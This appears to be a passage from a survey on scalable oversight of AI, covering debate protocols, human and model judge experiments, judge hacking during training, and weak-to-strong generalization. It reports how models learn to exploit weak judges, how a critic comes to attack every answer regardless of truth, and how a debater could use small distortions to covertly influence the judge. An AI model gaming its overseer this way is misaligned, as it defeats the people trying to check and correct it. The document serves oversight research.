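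The proof relies on the standard result that any PSPACE question can be written in the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃…", ending in a condition that H can check. Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values. If the whole statement is true, Alice can always keep it true whatever Bob chooses, and if it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. The debater who is right therefore wins if both play optimally.

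### Following a lie down to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to split her count between two halves of the range, and Bob points to a half that is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
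|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't get rid of it, because the two halves have to add up to the total she already claimed. The judge only had to check four additions and test one number.

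Doubling the range adds only one round. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, but the dispute still ends after 1,000 rounds.

### A weak judge, but a reliable one

The theorem sets no limit on how far ahead of the judge the debaters can be. The judge may not need to know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that starts with a proof thousands of pages long and narrows to one inference. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still conclude that the free functor is unique.

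The judge has to be right about the final step of the debate. A judge might be right about every number except 15, which they believe is prime. Alice can then claim one prime too many in any range that includes 15, count 15 as the extra prime, and win every time. An honest Alice would lose, because Bob could lead the dispute to 15 and the judge would side with him. So one mistaken belief leads the judge to the wrong decision in every debate about a range that includes 15.

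People have blind spots of this kind. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do in practice. Whether people meet that threshold is an empirical question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, that manipulative rhetoric, such as jargon and padding, moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using it.

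### Debaters of equal strength

Bob has to be able to find the wrong half in each round. If he couldn't count primes and had to guess, he would follow the lie all the way to 15 in only one of 16 debates on average. Over 1,000 rounds he would have almost no chance. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be about equally strong, which they achieve easily by having a model debate a copy of itself. If speaking first is an advantage, each pair can debate twice and swap places.

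When the model improves, both debaters improve, so neither gains an advantage over the other, even as the gap between them and the judge grows. This is the main difference between debate and proposals that need the overseer to stay smarter than the agent.

The theorem also requires that the honest side can find its argument. An honest Alice has to know how many primes are in every range Bob might dispute. For numbers of 1,000 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, so no real model could play her part. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

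### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how two equally strong debaters can have very unequal jobs. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater can find out which.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob knows that she is wrong, because standard tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a million ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. To find the false one, Bob would have to narrow down where the factor is, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he disputes a range at random, he will almost certainly pick a true statement and lose.

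Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She can make a million statements with almost no effort, but Bob has to solve one of the hardest problems in computing to refute them.

On this question Bob can also win by taking the judge through the test that shows the number isn't prime. Many questions have no such test. If Alice defends a rewrite of the company's entire login system with one claim for each interaction between two parts, Bob may have good reason to expect a flaw somewhere without being able to find it.

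The judge can't let Bob win whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because honest arguments are often long too, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about them. But if Bob loses whenever he can't locate the flaw, an opponent who uses an obfuscated argument wins. The judge has no obvious way to tell an obfuscated argument from a long honest one.

### Limiting debate to what the honest side can work out

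In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the work feasible for the debaters as well as the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol, which begins with a procedure, M, that would answer the question if someone carried it out in full. M can be written in ordinary language, and some of its steps require a human judgment. One debater, Alice, claims that M would answer "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the other, Bob, disputes this.

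Alice works through M one step at a time. Each step produces a 0 or a 1, and she first states the probability of a 1. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the step's result, so neither can control the outcome alone. In the original kind of debate, a dishonest Alice could choose the chance events in a simulation so that every step looked plausible but the overall result was very improbable.

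Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples that one step many times. Bob wins if Alice's probability is off by more than a fixed tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. The theorem is that when the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with a probability of at least 2/3 whatever Bob does. Both debaters need only polynomial time.

The theorem requires that if the probabilities of the human judgments all shift by at most ε, the probability of M's final answer shifts by at most Kε, for some constant K. Without this condition, errors too small for the judge to detect could add up to a wrong answer.

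The number of samples the judge needs depends on K:

192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150K rounded up.

The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the length of M, so in principle a judge can oversee a very long procedure by examining one step. But even for K = 1, it is about 20 million (with natural logarithms). If the disputed step is a human judgment, asking people the same question that many times is impractical, so a practical version would need far fewer samples or a reliable model of people's answers.

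The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because an honest debater can carry out all of M and notice where the opponent departs from it. This requires M to be a procedure that people trust and a model can complete. For larger problems, debaters would have to split claims into smaller ones without working them all out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, natural ways of doing this bring the obfuscated arguments back.

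### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a smaller claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

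Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. In the example of the 600-digit number, he could put each of Alice's million statements at 99.9999%. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all the statements are true would be

0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If each statement were 99.9995% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true would be less than 1%. Bob can therefore accept that each statement is almost certainly true and still reject the conclusion. To beat him, Alice has to find a statement where his estimate is clearly wrong, but she knows no more than he does about where the factor is.

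The same arithmetic can defeat an honest argument. If all million statements were true, a dishonest Bob could still put each at 99.9995%, and Alice couldn't show that any one estimate was far off. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. This rules out a chain of a million steps that must all hold, but allows a chain of ten, because ten steps at 99.9995% each all hold with a probability of 99.995%. An argument based on the average of a million measurements is also stable, because small errors in the measurements cause only a small error in the average.

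Under this assumption, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. So debaters of equal strength are again enough, but only for questions that have a stable argument. It is hard to know in advance whether a question like "is this patch safe?" has one.

### How little the judge has to read

Human judges have limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to always reach the right verdict.

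They keep this number small with cross-examination. Any computation on a question of fixed length can take the form of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its output and its two inputs, which takes at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

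For a circuit with a million gates, that is 23 bits. The number can't be much lower. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next places to look, so a judge who reads k bits can reach only about 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits.

The main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads on the order of log n bits can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus one fixed hint for each question length. So debate keeps all of its theoretical power even when the judge reads very little.

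These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments never arise. They also assume that the judge reads accurately. A judge who misreads 1% of bits reads all 23 correctly in only 79% of debates. Reading everything twice can reduce such slips, but it wouldn't correct a judge's mistaken belief, such as that 15 is prime.

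### When the judge is wrong

The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for a protocol that tolerates such convictions. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on the human's mistakes, because Bob could have replaced exactly those answers.

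With 16 numbers and ε = 1/16, Bob may change one answer. Suppose the judge thinks 15 is prime and Alice claims there are at least 7 primes below 16. The judge's answers support her, but Bob changes the answer for 15, and she loses. An honest Alice can't defend an exact count of 6 either, since Bob could change any answer to make the total wrong, but she can defend "at least 5". If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

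A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but in a debate, the debaters decide which questions reach the judge. They may learn to ask strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong, and the low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer no protection.

It is also unclear how to measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of these questions. Another is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. This second method would choose ε based on whether debate remains useful, and the resulting value may not be safe.

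In 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to "judge hacking", in which debaters exploit a judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury might help. Adding jurors with the same bias would not help. Carro and colleagues saw this when they set up panels of judges that all ran on one AI model and gave most of the judges the same false belief. Majority votes preserved the error, and seven judges did no better than three.

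Debate theorems usually define a correct answer by human judgments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows the human to make mistakes. Its protocol has only one debater, a model of unlimited power that makes a claim. A person checks details of the claim, rejecting it at the first failed check and accepting it after enough checks pass.

The guarantees require bounds on how often each check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Given these bounds, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc can keep the probability of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the model does. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

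One of their examples is Freivalds' test, which checks a claimed product of two large tables of numbers without redoing the multiplication. It multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Suppose the person makes a mistake in 10% of tests and the model always answers adequately. A wrong product then passes each test at most 50% + 10% = 60% of the time, and a correct one passes at least 90% of the time.

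| Number of tests | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

Running more tests rejects more false claims but also more true ones. If the person made mistakes in 1% of tests, then with five tests they would accept a wrong product at most 3% of the time and a correct one at least 95% of the time. The person can therefore be far weaker than the model, as long as each check is easy enough to do reliably. Nobody has measured either bound for a question like whether the login patch is safe.

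### Capable debaters, not honest ones

The debate theorems assume that the models are capable enough to play well, but not that anyone can give them honest goals. Critics sometimes object that debate needs models that already want to find the truth. Rohin Shah has replied that the debaters only have to try to win, and that the rules are meant to make honesty a winning strategy. He agrees that the judge has to want the truth and sees no problem with assuming it. The critic he was answering accepted that assumption for a human judge but called it wild for an AI judge.

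Shah also points out that many of the theorems show only that honesty is always a winning move, not that it is the only one. Holland and colleagues give an example from doubly-efficient debate. The judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can distort them slightly and still win. Over many steps, she can use these distortions to give the judge a good deal of information about some other matter she wants to influence. The debate then also serves a purpose that nobody approved, even though the verdict is correct.

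Real training may also never reach the optimal play that the theorems describe. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one can then win by lying again. Training against older versions of the opponent does not always prevent this. Irving and colleagues also have no proof that near-optimal play is nearly honest.

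*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists exploration guarantees among the things debate still needs, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. An exploration guarantee is an assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones. Without it, Bob might be able to see the flaw in the login patch but never try the argument that would win him the debate.

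## How well do weak judges do in real debates?

The debate theorems assume a judge who gets the last step right and debaters who find the best arguments. Real judges and debaters may not meet these assumptions, so researchers run debates and count how often the judge is right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a rater hears only from the agent.

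In the first experiments, short debates about stories did not make judges more accurate. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a successful experiment from the year before. Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Judges were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy.

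*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeated this with AI debaters in 2024. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but Michael points out that this AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge with better-calibrated confidence in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They also trained a model to debate. Debate was still the only method in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate.

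In all of these successes the judge couldn't see the story, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let weaker judges see everything the debaters saw. The reviewer of the login patch is in the same position as those weaker judges, because both files are open on the screen and the difficulty is working out how they interact.

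### When does a critic help?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the model defended its solution and there was no critic.

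The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 61% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The table shows gains in hundredths of macro-F1, which the researchers call points. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts, in a reviewed sample, for which the judge worked through the problem itself.

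| Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
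| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was at best barely better at this than a judge who had seen only the solution. Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection. For example, if the critic says that the login patch lets a thief stay logged in, the judge has to run the two-browser test instead of just noting the disagreement and going with its first impression.

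Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. But it does show that a judge much worse than the debater at solving problems can still benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight by itself, yet debate helped it about as much as it helped the larger Qwen judge, which could solve most of its problems.

In the pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the terms used for reward modeling, the critic raised d, the chance of catching a flaw, without lowering a, the approval rate for honest work. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

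### Is the judge checking or deferring?

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update, added competition mathematics and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new gains, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 on the mathematics problems of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the solution without any arguments. Debate beat consultancy there only because a one-sided defense had made the judge worse, so a gain over consultancy doesn't always mean that debate helped. The three original gains don't have this problem, because debate also beat a judge who had read only the solution, by 15 to 19 points.

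A commenter worried that macro-F1 favors debate because it rewards judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. The team then published plain accuracy figures. The three successful pairings gained 10.9, 10.8 and 7.6 percentage points over consultancy, and the other two gained 1.3 and 0.6, so the split remained. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a better grading procedure, not a debate opponent. The team agreed that its debates weren't adversarial. Nobody had trained these critics to win, so the results are weak evidence about critics that put winning ahead of being right.

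The judges may have been deferring to the critic. In the pairings with a gain, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the questions critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better critic's answers without scrutiny, in which case the judge would be only as reliable as the critic.

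### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. One experiment compared people's answers before and after a single debate, and another did the same for consultancy. The researchers also tested AI models weaker than the debaters as judges in place of people.

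| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma, and people in debates were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, was right nearly three-quarters of the time before reading the debates and did no better than guessing afterward.

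The human result is encouraging but modest. People in the debate group started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so becoming unsure would have been enough to produce part of their improvement. After the debate they were still wrong about 40% of the time. More confident judgments were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of readers were that confident.

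Letting judges talk to each other afterwards did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had planted the judges' initial beliefs, so ordinary panels may behave differently.

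### Letting the debaters agree

If weak judges have trouble choosing between two arguments, the debaters could try to settle the question themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed. The models looked for the exact point that divided them, and each could switch to the other's answer instead of defending its own. After up to five turns, a weak judge read the exchange and decided.

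| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

One of the two models was right on each question, so a judge guessing between their answers would have scored 50%. Debate gave these judges no useful information about which side to believe. Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using one of their two pairs of strong models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

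The weak judges succeeded mostly by going along with the strong models. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so it had almost no influence on the outcome. Before any discussion, the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time, so a judge who knew which model was better could have scored slightly higher by always trusting its initial answer.

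Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith. This is a much stronger assumption than the one behind debate, where the other debater is supposed to expose a lie. Two copies of the coding agent might quickly agree that the login patch is safe because both missed the flaw or both were optimizing for approval, and a weak judge would accept their conclusion.

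### Training against a judge

In the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts had no effect on how the models behaved later. When verdicts are used as rewards, training can lead models to exploit the judge's weaknesses (judge hacking), with or without a debate.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge far ahead of the agent is safe from this. Wang trained two small models on grade-school math without any debate, mostly against judges larger than the agent. Judges approved more answers as training went on, but no pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger agent improved by 5.4 points, though the smaller one showed no clear gain. These are the results for the smaller agent, which had half a billion parameters, with three judges from the same family:

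| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers approved, before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

Even a judge about 15 times the agent's size ended up approving nearly half of the agent's wrong answers. The judge's skill at telling right from wrong answers predicted how badly it would be fooled (correlation −0.69). The size of its lead over the agent was a weaker predictor (−0.30, which could be chance). In one comparison, the agent learned to fool the judge with the larger lead sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang can't cleanly separate the effects of skill and lead, and the judge was at least as strong as the agent in nearly all of them. But the results suggest that developers should worry about how good the judge is, as well as whether it is ahead of the agent.

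### Can a critic protect the judge?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with an agent that became better than its judge at solving competition math problems. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of human raters. Alice writes a solution to a problem, Bob criticizes it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes favor Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model learned both roles. The judge, a smaller model that received no training, could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

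When Alice trained alone, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept climbing. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% for Alice alone, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% for an agent trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the weak judge had cost. Kenton and colleagues care less about these two points than about the stability. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know when to stop a training run that is about to get worse.

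Next they made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the agent exploited it faster. A critique slowed this down, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further, bringing accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critique alone. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' tests. So extra rounds may be worth adding mainly when the judge has trouble working out the answer itself.

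The incentives also overrode instructions, whether bad or good. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training brought accuracy back to about the same peak. Bob learned to attack almost everything, even when told to confirm correct solutions, because only a verdict against Alice earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction to give wrong answers a mild test, since they had not trained the model to have bad goals of its own.

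### The critic exploits the judge too

In early runs, Bob learned to exploit the judge and won on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post of the same title. All the successful runs limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

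Some exploitation by Bob may be tolerable. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's answers improve. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Kenton and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, on easier math problems, in which the agent became more accurate even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge. A correct solution can still be the hardest to attack, even unfairly. But the early runs show that this stops working if Bob wins no matter what Alice writes.

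The word limit can keep out sound objections as well as misleading ones, because some flaws take longer to explain. Bob could describe the login flaw in 50 words, but a flaw that depends on ten files might not fit into 150.

Judge hacking also transfers easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the agent trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the agent trained by the judge kept more of its ability to win approval. They suggest this is because a weakness in the judge is much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Other defenses failed, and showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in reward modeling, led to faster exploitation.

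It is unclear whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that a fixed critic gave no benefit over having none. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found that an untrained critic did help, in a study of 28 problems in coding, logic and formal mathematics. Instead of training models, the group sampled 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful ones. On the coding problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic prevented this drop, and choosing better critiques made no measurable difference. This method applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run, so a trained critic might matter only once the agent has learned to get past an untrained one.

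### What a wider gap would do

As models improve, one of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions becomes easier to meet, but the other may become harder. The critic improves along with the agent, so it will more often see flaws that the judge misses. But the judge may find the critic's objections harder to check. In their experiments, the judges that stopped checking were among the weakest.

One experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how the second condition could fail. When they rewarded Bob for giving the correct verdict on Alice's solutions, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, progress was slow. They don't know whether this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or because its votes were too noisy. Either way, a strong critic may be able to recognize a wrong solution but unable to convince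 a weaker judge that it is wrong.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training could start to lead debaters away from the truth at that point. Debate leads toward the truth only while the changes that raise a debater's score also tend to make it more accurate. Once the debaters outgrow the judge, sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible may score highest. This happened to Alice without Bob. With Bob it didn't happen during the run, but that agent was only moderately stronger than its judge, and the answers were math results that are either right or wrong. A weak judge would find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on questions of judgment or taste.

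Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use today's models as judges when training the next generation, with people writing the rules of debate and auditing the results. That would keep the gap between judge and debater fairly small at each step. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using debate or similar oversight protocols in production. Undocumented use is possible, since laboratories don't publish everything about how they train their models.

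## How much can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer keeps making mistakes, and the stronger model has to learn something better than the labels it gets.

Suppose a company's reviewers label thousands of patches as safe or unsafe but miss every flaw that involves two files. A strong model trained on those labels might learn to miss the same flaws, or it might catch them using what it learned about security in earlier training.

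Burns and colleagues measured how far this goes by putting small models in the reviewers' place. Their design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels the other half and makes some mistakes.
2. Fine-tune a strong model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the strong model can do on this task.

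The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

### What GPT-4 learned from much smaller models

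Burns and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 on models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The 22 language tasks were all yes-or-no questions about topics such as simple science, common sense or the mood of a tweet. The models also had to find the best move in chess puzzles and, for reward modeling, predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer.

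| Task | PGR with plain training | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | PGR rose |
| Chess | From near 0 to above 0.4 | PGR fell |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every pairing, even though training had rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels.

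In chess, the students' accuracy leveled off as the gap widened. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles. A medium-sized student that reaches 40% against a ceiling of 60% has a PGR of 0.5. A larger student that reaches 42% against a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of only 0.37, even though it solves slightly more puzzles. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models had done before this training. PGR doesn't reveal this loss because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before training.

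The result for reward modeling matters most for oversight because in RLHF the reward model's scores shape what the agent learns. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.1 means the strong model's reward judgments are right 63% of the time, a gain of only 3 points out of a possible 30. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

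They found a partial remedy for this task. Before the student saw any labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without telling it which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Stopping the training when accuracy peaked raised it further, to between 0.3 and 0.4. But finding that peak requires true labels, so the researchers called this cheating.

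### Letting the student disagree

On the language tasks, a different change helped much more. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Its effect is to replace each of the supervisor's labels with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

The supervisor's label is a probability, and the student's answer is either 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

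Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that a patch is safe at 60%, and the student thinks the patch is unsafe. With α at 0.75, the target is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15.

Plain training would have pulled the student toward 60%. The new target pulls it toward 15%, so the student mostly keeps its own opinion.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the datasets, the student came close to its ceiling. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training, which makes sense if they have less knowledge worth preserving.

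The formula does not take into account whether the supervisor or the student is right. If the supervisor correctly gives a patch a 90% chance of being safe and the student wrongly thinks it is unsafe, the target is 0.225, and the student learns to keep its error. The method helps when the student's opinions are better than the supervisor's on the questions where they differ, as they usually were on the language tasks. An overseer who used it on a model with a confident but mistaken view of what people want would strengthen that view.

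The method is also practical only for questions with a few possible answers whose proportions are roughly known. To turn the student's probabilities into verdicts, Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", because they had balanced the datasets that way. None of their methods worked in all three settings.

### Nine AI agents on the same problem

By 2026, AI agents could do this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. In 2023, students had recovered little of the gap on this kind of task.

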